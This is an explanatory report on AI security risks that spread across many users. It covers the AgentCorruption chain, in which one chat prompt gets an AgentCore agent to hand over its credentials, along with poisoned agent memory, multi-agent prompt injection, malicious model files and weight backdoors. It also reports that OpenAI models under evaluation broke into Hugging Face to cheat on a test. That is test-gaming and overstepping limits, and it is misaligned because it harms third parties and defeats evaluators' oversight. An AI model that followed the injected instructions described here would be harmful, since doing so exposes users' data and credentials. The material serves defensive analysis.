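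Jailbreaks can also be spoken. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) describes attacks using synthetic speech on OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. On one benchmark, changing the wording and vocal delivery raised the success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 87% to 96%. These models are now old, and the speaker in a jailbreak is the user, so the result provides little evidence about whether a stranger could take over someone else's assistant.

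### What is known about Alexa+

No independent researcher appears to have published a security test of the live Alexa+ service. Some people may have tested it privately under the confidentiality rules of Amazon's device bounty. Amazon's automated red teaming of its voice model, Nova 2 Sonic, does not replace a test of the whole product.

The older research applies only partly to Alexa+. Ultrasound and laser attacks exploit the microphone, so switching to Alexa+ doesn't protect an old Echo from them. Attacks that relied on how Alexa chose a skill or handled a command may no longer work, because the software has changed.

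Chen and colleagues' method would be difficult to use against Alexa+ because it needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one, and Amazon and Anthropic keep the weights of Nova and Claude private. The researchers also say that their attacks don't yet transfer well between model families. If Alexa+ transcribes a request before passing it to a language model, an attacker would also have to fool the transcription step.

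A successful attack could now do more damage. In July 2026, Wilmot reported that Alexa+ was gaining more smart-home controls, outside services and ways to pay (*Alexa+ just got a major free update*, 2026). By October, it could book holidays by voice (Wilmot, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, 2026). A holiday booked by an attacker could cost far more than the small purchases in the 2022 experiments, and may be harder to cancel.

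### How far a sound can spread

An attacker who visited eight homes every day would need about 340 years to reach a million homes. Most attacks through sound are therefore a greater concern for someone with a stalker or a hostile former partner than for Alexa's users as a whole.

An attacker could use a broadcast to reach speakers without visiting each home. Suppose a million people hear a radio advert containing an Alexa command, 20% of them have an Echo within range, and 5% of those speakers carry out the command. The attack would then succeed in 10,000 homes. But listeners could also hear the command, and Amazon would suddenly receive the same recording from thousands of speakers, which should make the attack fairly easy to recognise and block.

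Inaudible commands are harder to broadcast because many ordinary devices can't reproduce the necessary frequencies well. Zhang and colleagues suggested hiding the commands in online videos, but when they used a phone's built-in speaker, they placed the target watch only 2 cm away.

A recording sent to the model as a file avoids these problems because the sound doesn't have to cross a room. In one test, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, and the smallest model they studied responded 58% of the time that it couldn't hear the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. Preparing the shorter attack took less than two hours on two graphics processors. An attacker who put such a clip in a popular podcast could reach every listener who asked a vulnerable model to summarise the episode, including those without a smart speaker.

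## Cloud agent platforms where one agent could reach all the others

A company's customer-service chatbot is exposed to more strangers than a family's smart speaker, because anyone who visits the company's website can use it. If that chatbot is an agent in a cloud account, the same account may hold other agents that the public should never reach, such as one that handles payroll. In 2026, two groups of researchers showed that on Amazon's agent platform, an attacker who took over one agent could reach the others if the customer had kept the platform's default permissions.

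### What an agent gets when its owner writes no permissions

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. The customer writes the agent's code and packs it into a container image, a file that holds the code and everything it needs to run. AgentCore supplies a computer to run the agent, a memory store for past conversations, and a code interpreter where the agent can run code it writes.

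Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which isolates its program from the others. But the agent also needs services outside that machine, for example to look up an earlier conversation. AWS decides which requests to allow by checking the agent's execution role, a list of permissions. To prove that it holds this role, the agent uses temporary credentials, which it gets from a "metadata service" at a fixed address inside its virtual machine. The security company BeyondTrust notes that AgentCore's code interpreter and browser tool get their credentials the same way.

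AWS advises customers to start an agent's role with no permissions and add only what each task requires, a principle known as least privilege. A dentist's booking agent, for example, might need to call one model, use its own memory and write to its own log. Identifying these permissions takes time, and the agent stops working if one is missing. Customers can avoid this work by using a default role, which is the set of permissions an agent receives when the customer doesn't write one.

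### The starter toolkit's role

AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent with a single command. It creates the environment where the agent runs, a memory store, storage for the container image and an execution role. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that many of the role's permissions had an asterisk, which means "all" in AWS, where they should have named a single memory or image.

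| What the role covered | What an attacker with one agent could do |
|---|---|
| Every agent's memory | Read other agents' conversations or change them |
| Every code interpreter | Run code with that interpreter's permissions, which could be broader than the agent's |
| Every container image | Download the source code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Every agent | Start an agent that has higher privileges |

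Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode". Reading another agent's memory still required that memory's ID, which ends in a string of random characters and was the only practical protection for the memory. The researchers used the permission to download images to get the other agent's container image, and found the ID in a text file inside it.

Unit 42's attack chain starts with an agent that the attacker already controls. Unit 42 demonstrated stealing images and the route into memory. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports that all four routes in the table worked when Mitigant rebuilt the attack. Mitigant sells attack simulation software, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can read the role's permissions.

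### How one chat message was enough

The missing first step came on October 8, 2026, when Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, published a chain of attacks called AgentCorruption. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes the starting point as a single prompt to an agent that the public can use. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, and Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, set out how the attack went on from there:

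1. The researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to the researchers' server, and it did.
2. They copied the credentials to their own computer, where these still worked. From then on they sent requests straight to AWS and no longer needed the agent.
3. They listed the names of the account's logs, which revealed the IDs of all the agents and memories in that AWS region.
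4. They used the default role's permissions to download other agents' images, call internal agents, read private conversations and collect the keys that agents used for outside services.
5. They wrote instructions of their own into other agents' memories.

A filter that screens chat messages might stop the request in the first step, but it can't stop anything after the second step because the attacker is no longer talking to a model. The logs made the attack easier than Unit 42's version, since the attacker didn't have to search through images for a memory's ID.

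The researchers built the agent themselves, so their test doesn't show how many companies' public agents would have obeyed. Zenity argued that the fault was in the platform rather than the tool, because anything that can send traffic out can reach the metadata service. That claim is a little too broad, since a booking agent whose only tool contacts the practice's own calendar can't be told to contact a different address. But tools that can open any web page are common, because agents need them to look things up.

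Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no sign that criminals used the attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the stolen credentials belong to a real agent, so many of the attacker's requests would look like that agent's normal work. Requests from an unfamiliar computer would be a clue, but only if someone was checking for them.

### How a broad role changes the odds

Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each has a 2% chance per year of being hijacked, independently of the others. If each agent has its own narrow role, the company should expect 20 × 2% = 0.4 exposed agents a year. If they all have the default role, one hijacking exposes all 20. The chance of at least one hijacking a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so the expected number of exposed agents is 20 × 0.33, or about 6.6.

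In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, sharing a flaw made the worst year worse but left the average loss unchanged. Here the average loss rises almost 17-fold, because a broad role turns each small failure into a large one.

The payroll agent's owner has the most to lose. That agent's risk rises from 2% to 33%, even if nobody has changed its code. The increase could be larger in practice, because strangers normally can't talk to a payroll agent at all. The agent's security now depends on the company's most exposed chatbot, which a different team may have built quickly.

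### Why poisoned memory outlasts stolen credentials

Temporary credentials expire within hours. An attacker who still controls the public agent can use it to get new ones until the company shuts the agent down or narrows its role. Neither measure removes an entry in another agent's long-term memory, which stays until somebody deletes it. That agent may read the entry again in each new conversation.

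Zenity's researchers used an entry that told the agent to check a web page they controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. An attacker could then change the agent's behaviour at any time by editing the page, without accessing the AWS account again. Spcnet.it reports that the researchers also got an agent to keep sending them its users' conversations.

A poisoned entry can keep an attack going after the stolen credentials expire. As a rough example, suppose an agent has ten conversations an hour. An attacker with stolen credentials that last six hours can interfere with 60 conversations, while a poisoned entry that lasts 30 days, the retention period in Unit 42's test set-up, can affect 7,200.

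Ben Nassi's colleague Or Yair did something similar to Gemini when he got it to save a false name for its user. The damage can be worse in a company's agent, because many people may talk to it and none of them can see its memory. Cleaning up is also harder than replacing a password, because the memory store holds ordinary sentences collected from conversations, and a malicious one may look much like a customer's preference. The company could delete everything written since the break-in, but only if it knows when that was, and it would also lose the genuine memories from that period.

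### How long AWS took

Cornelißen gives the dates from Zenity's account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can be made to hand over its credentials |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| February 14 | AWS makes newly deployed agents use a stricter metadata service |
| February 25 | AWS says it is working on the underlying cause; the role is unchanged |
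| April 12 | AWS closes the December report as "informative" |
| June 22 | Zenity checks again and finds the role unchanged |
| September 29 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| October 8 | Zenity publishes |

The delay in fixing the role should be counted from January 12, when Zenity reported it, because the December report was about the metadata service. AWS took between 161 and 260 days to narrow the role, and Zenity doesn't know exactly when the change came. Fixing the metadata service took 51 days. AWS may have known about the broad permissions for longer, since Unit 42 reported the toolkit's role on November 17, eight weeks before Zenity did, and the permissions in the two reports overlap heavily.

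The stricter metadata service requires a caller to request a token and present it to get the credentials. According to Spcnet.it, getting the token takes a different type of web request, which makes the attack much harder. The attack no longer works for an agent whose tool can only fetch pages, but it could still work for one that can run commands or choose the type of request. In a test on haitmg.pl, the metadata service refused the old type of request, but code inside the sandbox could still reach the address that issues tokens.

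Narrowing the role helped more, because it limits the damage no matter how an attacker gets the credentials. Zenity found that by September 29 the default role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or collect secrets from AWS's password store.

### Documented behaviour and shared responsibility

AWS disputes that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability. It told reporters that the research showed expected and documented behaviour, and that access from one account to another requires explicit authorisation. It had similarly told Unit 42 that the starter toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system".

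AWS has a reasonable case on the metadata service. An agent needs a source of credentials, and AWS warns in its documentation that any code inside the virtual machine can retrieve them. Under shared responsibility, the customer decides what an agent may do, and a customer who writes a narrow role is at little risk from this attack. AWS's *runtime security best practices* covers least privilege and the division of responsibility, so the advice was available to customers who looked for it.

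The case for holding the customer responsible for permissions is much weaker with the default role, which AWS wrote and the customer only left in place. Eswar reports that AWS's guidance recommends giving an agent no more privileges than the people who use it. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about opening hours has no right to read the payroll agent's conversations, so a public agent with the default role went against this guidance from the start.

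AWS was also late to warn customers about using the toolkit in production. Unit 42 says that AWS added the note about "development and testing purposes" to the documentation after the researchers had reported the problem. AWS described the toolkit as a way to deploy agents, so a customer who used it before the note appeared could easily have missed that its role was meant only for trials. A working prototype often becomes the finished product because rebuilding it costs money and makes no visible difference.

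In *there is no safe starter kit*, AppSec Labs complains that AWS's fix for the toolkit amounted to documentation, and says it constantly sees its clients running such defaults. AppSec Labs sells security advice and gives no figures, so this doesn't establish how common the problem is. The claim is still plausible, because a warning only helps people who read it. A narrow default would also protect the rest.

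AWS eventually narrowed the default role that Zenity had tested, which shows that it could make the default safer and still offer the service. The change isn't an admission of a flaw, since companies often improve products that already meet their own standards.

A better default may do little for agents that already exist. The toolkit creates roles in the customer's own account, and a later change to the toolkit wouldn't normally alter them. Mitigant says users are now advised to move from the starter toolkit to a newer AgentCore tool, but moving doesn't by itself remove the old roles, so each customer has to find and replace them. If a dental practice buys its booking assistant from a software firm, only the firm can do this, and the practice can't see which role the assistant has.

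### Flaws in the code around the agents

In September 2026, BeyondTrust published two flaws in another part of AgentCore, its Python software kit, which developers build into their agents. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that the kit had a helper for installing extra software packages in the code interpreter. The helper put the package's name into a command, so an attacker could supply a "name" that added a second command, which could then read the interpreter's credentials.

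AWS had tried to prevent this with an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Version 1.6.1 replaced the list with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too, using a part of the naming format that the rule allowed. Version 1.18.1 fixed the second flaw. The attack needed a vulnerable version, a name that the attacker could influence and an interpreter with a role attached. It did not break out of the virtual machine, and the damage again depended on the role's permissions.

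AWS gave both flaws a CVSS score of 7.3 out of 10, and each has a CVE number, so a company's security software can find the old versions and prompt an update. The default role had no CVE number. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* explains that this is because the role was a default, not a bug. Spcnet.it found no CVE for AgentCorruption either. A company that relied on the CVE catalogue would have learned about the package names but not about the role, which could expose all of the company's agents.

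Cutting an agent off from the internet would make credentials harder to steal, but this protection has had gaps. Unit 42 had earlier found that code in the interpreter's closed sandbox could send data out through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. According to Spcnet.it, BeyondTrust reported a similar problem, with a CVSS score of 7.5.

Agents may also share tools. *Inside the Agent Stack*, an earlier Zenity Labs study of AgentCore, describes a central registry through which many of a company's agents can use the same tools. In its scenario, an attacker controls the server behind one of these tools and releases a new version. Instructions hidden in the tool's description make an agent send new sales leads to the attacker, and more instructions in the tool's replies make it encrypt the leads in the company's own records. A narrow role would help only partly, because a sales agent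 needs permission to read and change leads.

### Agents on other platforms

Researchers have also examined agent platforms other than AgentCore. In July 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a finding it called "Rogue Agent" in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. Zenity's list of research includes an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, in which an attacker could steal data by sending a message through a company's web form, without any employee clicking anything.

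Agents in Bedrock Agents, an older Amazon product, are by contrast supposed to reach one another. A supervisor agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialists. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack on an AWS sample application that gives advice on saving energy. The application had one supervisor and three specialists, all running on Nova Premier. Posing as an ordinary user, the researchers got the supervisor to describe its specialists and then to pass instructions to one of them unchanged. The solar panel agent then filed a false support ticket asking for a refund.

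The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. They ran the attacks with Amazon's filter for prompt attacks turned off. Turning it on stopped all of them, so the protection depends on the customer enabling it. The filter works here because each step of the attack is a message to a model. In AgentCorruption, most steps were direct requests to AWS, which only the role's permissions could have blocked.

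### Separate accounts with the same weakness

Neither Unit 42 nor Zenity got from one AWS customer's account into another's. If a hospital and a shoe shop had both kept the unsafe default role, credentials stolen from the shop would not have given access to anything at the hospital, but an attacker could have used the same method on each separately. Flaws that do let an attacker cross between customers, such as some in the code that serves models, are a different problem.

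As an invented example, suppose 10,000 companies use the platform, one in five has a public agent that can open any web address, half of those agents kept the default role, and 30% of the agents with that role obey the attacker's message. The attack then works on 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 300 companies. A program could send all the messages in an afternoon, so having to attack each company separately wouldn't slow the attacker much.

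One successful attack on a flaw that crosses between tenants might expose all 10,000, including those that configured everything correctly. If the problem is an unsafe default, a careful company can protect itself by writing its own role. It can also put sensitive agents in a separate account, which would have kept Zenity's attack away from them. But the 300 failures would still be correlated, because they have the same cause and could all happen on the day the method becomes public.

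Separate AWS accounts also don't always separate the people affected, because a software firm may serve all its customers from one account. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design in which all customers share one running agent service, and only the firm's own code keeps their data apart. The platform won't catch every mistake in that code. AWS warns that AgentCore checks a session ID's format but not whether it belongs to the user who sends it, so the firm must check that itself.

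If such a firm sold booking assistants to 1,000 dental practices and kept the old default role, an attacker could have started from the chat window on one practice's website. With the stolen credentials, the attacker could have bypassed the firm's code, requested the conversations directly from AWS, and read messages from patients of all 1,000 practices. By AWS's definition, the attack would have stayed within one customer's account.

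## Model marketplaces: reused names, unsafe files and shared serving code

The AgentCore attacks would have worked much the same with any model. Many customers get their models from a model marketplace, a hosted catalogue where they can run or download models made by several developers. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, which hosts millions. Google's Model Garden, Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock are catalogues inside cloud services, and Model Garden and Foundry offer many models from Hugging Face.

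When a customer picks a model, the marketplace looks up its name, a program loads its files, and serving code runs it, often on hardware shared with other customers. Researchers have found serious flaws at each step. Most of these flaws let an attacker take over the computer that runs the model without having to fool the model.

### Names that changed owner

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the owner's account name and the model's own name. Developers write this name into their code, and the program downloads whatever files are stored under it. After an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this.

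In their invented example, an organisation called DentalAI publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images, and many medical products come to rely on it. DentalAI later deletes its account. An attacker registers the DentalAI name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name, and the products then fetch the malicious model.

The deletion usually gives some warning, because the products stop working until the attacker's version appears. That warning disappears if another company buys DentalAI and moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the products keep working and nobody has a reason to update the name in their code. If an attacker registers the old account name after the deletion, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

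Saraf and Balassiano found that several Hugging Face models that customers could deploy on Vertex AI, the Google service that includes the Model Garden, belonged to accounts that no longer existed. Google still marked these models as verified, which only meant that they would run on Vertex AI. The researchers registered one of the missing account names, uploaded a model that connected to their server, and deployed it. This gave them control of the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They found more abandoned names in Google's Kaggle catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects. They don't report testing Bedrock.

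Each victim loads the malicious model into its own environment, so this attack doesn't break the separation between tenants. It can still reach Google customers, Microsoft customers and people who run the model at home, all at the same time. The attacker doesn't have to look for victims, because the victims' own software fetches the model.

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. An attacker might still re-register a deleted name before the next scan, which would then find an existing account. The researchers describe no similar change at Microsoft, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

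*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a related mistake in Google's software kit for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model, the kit first put it in online storage under a default name that anyone who knew the customer's project ID could work out. If storage with that name already existed, the kit used it without checking who owned it, so an attacker could create the storage first and wait for the customer's model to arrive.

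The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model before Google's service read it. In Hadad's test, an automated program did it in 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and stole credentials that also gave access to models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. The attacker could work entirely from a separate Google Cloud account, so the attack crossed between tenants. It worked only if the customer relied on the default storage and hadn't used it before in that region.

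Hadad reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating. Google added random characters to the storage name on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15. Both changes came in new versions of the kit, so each customer still had to install an update.

### Files that run code when a program opens them

Hadad's swapped model could run code because it was a pickle file. Pickle is the standard way to save objects in Python, the language most AI developers use. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a function. A normal model file uses these calls to rebuild its tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer. The commands run while the program is still opening the file, before it can check whether the file contains a model.

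Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by leaving out the instructions. The file lists the tables with their sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. The loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but pickle runs an attacker's code even when there is no bug.

A safe format for the weights doesn't protect the rest of the download, which may include settings and Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found on November 24. An AI agent had published a fake version of a Llama model whose settings pointed to a program for stealing passwords and keys. If a user loaded the model and allowed the publisher's code to run, the program would start before any weights loaded. The agent tested it on its own machine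 and so published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Attackers have also used GGUF, a popular format for running models on a home computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation in the form the model expects. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

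ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how the poisoned models worked. Two of them carried a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, stored after the weights in a place that the software that runs models does not read. The program did nothing by itself. On November 26 the publisher changed the template so that the model began each reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. The templates of the other three models told AI coding agents to download and run a script.

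The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and probably far fewer computers were infected. The two models with the Windows program account for 1,946 of the downloads. Düzgün counted the downloads on November 27, a day after the publisher added the command, so most of those copies probably lacked it. Somebody, or an agent with access to the computer, also had to run the command. But adding the command later could help the attacker, because a scan of the template before November 26 would have found nothing wrong. All five models were still online when Düzgün published.

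A rate of five models in 3.3 million makes scanning harder, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless model in 1,000 would produce about 3,300 false alarms along with those five. The count covers a single moment and leaves out whatever Hugging Face had already removed. In June, Underhill (2026) reported a flaw in Hugging Face's software that let malicious models run code (*Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*). In October, Antipov (2026) reported that fake copies of the Qwen2 model were mining cryptocurrency on the computers of people who ran them (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular fakes contained no model.

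Some attackers use a marketplace only for its good reputation. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised video game cheats. At least one of the installers contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. A scanner that checks only model files would miss these pages.

### One unsafe function in six inference servers

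An inference server takes users' requests and runs the loaded model, often across several machines that send each other messages. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack received these messages using a function from the ZeroMQ messaging library that treats each message as a pickle file. The server didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on it.

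Oligo then found nearly the same code in software from other companies and named the pattern ShadowMQ. In November 2025 it published this history:

| Software | CVE number | State of the repair in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with plain text data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer, safe engine the default |
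| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in May 2025 by checking that messages are genuine |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | Still vulnerable |

The flaw spread because developers copied each other's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo blames competition and poor documentation rather than carelessness. Open-source AI projects compete on speed, so developers reuse code that already runs fast, and the documentation rarely warns that the function is dangerous.

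Someone who switched from vLLM to SGLang to avoid the flaw would still have been exposed to it. vLLM and SGLang are also the two tools for running Ergo, Amazon's open model. Fixing vLLM doesn't fix code that another project had already copied from it. The flaw has no CVE number in SGLang or Sarathi-Serve, which makes it easier to overlook there, as with AgentCore's default role.

The Hacker News (2025) gives two CVSS severity scores for the Llama flaw, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical) out of 10. NVIDIA's flaw also scored 9.3. The danger in practice depends on whether strangers can reach the server. Oligo found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers, but it doesn't report how many ran vulnerable code or give any example of criminals using the flaw. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has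 some interest in making the problem look large.

If a company runs its own server, an attacker who exploits ShadowMQ gets only that company's data. If a cloud provider runs several customers' models on the same vulnerable cluster, the other customers would also be at risk.

### From one customer's model to everyone else's

A marketplace that runs models for its customers is running code written by strangers. In research published in April 2024, the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model in the pickle format to Hugging Face and asked the site to run it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and put warnings on dangerous ones, but still ran them because many developers used the format.

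The researchers' code ran in a shared cluster on AWS. As in AgentCorruption, it could request credentials from a metadata service, and the credentials it received belonged to the underlying machine rather than to the researchers' own model. Those credentials gave access to further secrets that an attacker could have used to reach other customers. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that Wiz's researchers could view and change private models on a site that 50,000 organisations used.

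Wiz found a second route, through Spaces, where customers host small AI applications. All the applications shared one internal store of container images, and a program that ran while Hugging Face was building an application could overwrite other customers' images. An attacker could have inserted code into another customer's application without touching any model. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to reduce both risks and later began using Wiz's products.

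Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, published the following month, describes a different weakness at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. The researchers uploaded a malicious container and found that it shared a network connection with a trusted Replicate program. That program was exchanging unencrypted traffic with a queue that held many customers' requests. By adding their own commands to this traffic, the researchers could read a prompt and its answer, and change the answer before the customer received it. They tested this on a second account of their own.

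The attack needed low-level access to the network and unencrypted traffic. Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* says the company knew the traffic was unencrypted but thought the containers' isolation gave it time to add encryption. It had overlooked the shared connection. Replicate removed the network access on February 2, 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's report, and finished encrypting the traffic on February 20. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

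Hugging Face and Replicate had each made mistakes in their own systems, but in July 2025 Wiz published a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many clouds use to give containers access to NVIDIA's AI chips. A malicious container could take full control of the machine it ran on, including whatever other customers were running there. Wiz's researchers had already demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, winning $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

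Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, with a CVSS score of 9.0. It affects versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. The entry also gives an estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud services. Many of those services may run only their own containers, in which case an attacker would first need another way in. Providers that put each tenant in a separate virtual machine are also safer, because an attacker who breaks out of a container reaches only that tenant's virtual machine.

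A CVSS score can reflect that an attack crosses a security boundary like this one. The NVIDIA flaw scored 9.0, and an otherwise identical flaw whose effects stayed inside the container would have scored 8.0.

### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Researchers found all of those isolation flaws and stopped once they had demonstrated them. In July 2026, somebody else's software broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the attack started with a malicious dataset (the site hosts training data as well as models). Two flaws in the code that processes datasets let the dataset run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines. The intruder took control of that machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

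The intruder was a group of AI agents, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of their actions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face didn't know whose model the agents used. On July 21, OpenAI stated that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. The models broke in to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking, because they had inferred that Hugging Face might host its solutions.

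The agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. When it published its report, Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It found no changes to public models, datasets or applications. An intruder with the same access and worse intentions might have tried to alter a popular model, which would have put every company that later downloaded it at risk.

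The attack worked in roughly the same way as Wiz's in 2024. In both cases Hugging Face processed a stranger's file, which ran code that found credentials for more of the system. Hugging Face's scanning had concentrated on model files, but this time the dangerous file was a dataset. Hugging Face has since closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

Hugging Face first sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

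### What each check covers

Marketplaces and their customers can check a model in several ways, and each check would stop some of these attacks.

| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning files | Malicious code that resembles something the scanner knows | New disguises, and changes made after the scan |
| Safe file format | Code hidden among the weights | Code or templates elsewhere in the download |
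| Signing | Files that someone changed after the publisher signed them | A publisher who is dishonest or has lost the signing key |
| Fixed version identifier | A model that someone has replaced or updated | Anything already wrong with the chosen version |
| Publisher check | Impostors and abandoned names | A genuine account that an attacker has taken over |
| Safety score | Harmful answers to the test questions | Behaviour that the test questions don't set off |

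To guard against reused names, Saraf and Balassiano recommend that the customer's code request one exact version of the model, using an identifier computed from the files' contents. An attacker who registers an abandoned name can't produce different files with the same identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the malicious model. The researchers also suggest keeping a checked copy in the customer's own storage, which protects the customer even if the original disappears. With either method, a customer who never changes the version also misses repairs.

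Pinning the version would have given only partial protection against the two models with the hidden Windows program. A customer who pinned it before November 26 wouldn't have received the template that printed the command, but would already have had the program on their computer.

A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular set of files. Signatures would also protect against reused names if the customer's software accepted only the original publisher's key. If it accepts any valid signature, the attacker can sign the malicious model with a new key. Neither signatures nor version identifiers help someone who chooses a model that was bad from the start, and all five of Düzgün's malicious models came from their original publishers' accounts.

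Those five were also advertised as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had modified them so they no longer refused harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July. A malware scanner is unlikely to flag most of them, because the change is in the weights and the files run no unexpected code. A safety score should reveal the missing refusals quickly, since the model will answer a tester's harmful questions.

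None of these checks reliably detects hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Wiz's malicious model on Hugging Face answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when it received a secret keyword. A scanner could find that behaviour because Wiz had put it in code attached to the model. If an attacker instead trains a backdoor into the weights, for example with poisoned documents, the file contains only numbers. It can be in a safe format, have a valid signature and come from a real publisher who doesn't know about the backdoor.

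A safety test would find the backdoor only if one of its questions contained the trigger. Suppose the trigger is two consecutive words that the attacker picked at random from a vocabulary of 20,000, so there are 400 million possible pairs. A test with 10,000 questions of 200 words each covers at most about 2 million of those pairs, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of including the trigger. Even if it did include the trigger, the testers would have to notice that one strange answer among 10,000 was more than an ordinary mistake.

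A software firm that builds a booking assistant on a downloaded model therefore can't rule out a backdoor by checking the files. It can choose a model from a developer with a reputation to lose and limit what the assistant may do, as it would against prompt injection.

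## European rules that count downstream users

A software firm that builds on someone else's model can't easily check how well the developer tested it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them. Regulators can extend this duty to the developer of another model partly because many businesses use that model. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers smart speakers and other connected products. Since September 2026, their manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

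### How reach became a legal test

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of foundation models with "systemic risk". The copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition also refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that depend on a model.

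Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model can enter this group in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, which the Commission can make on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

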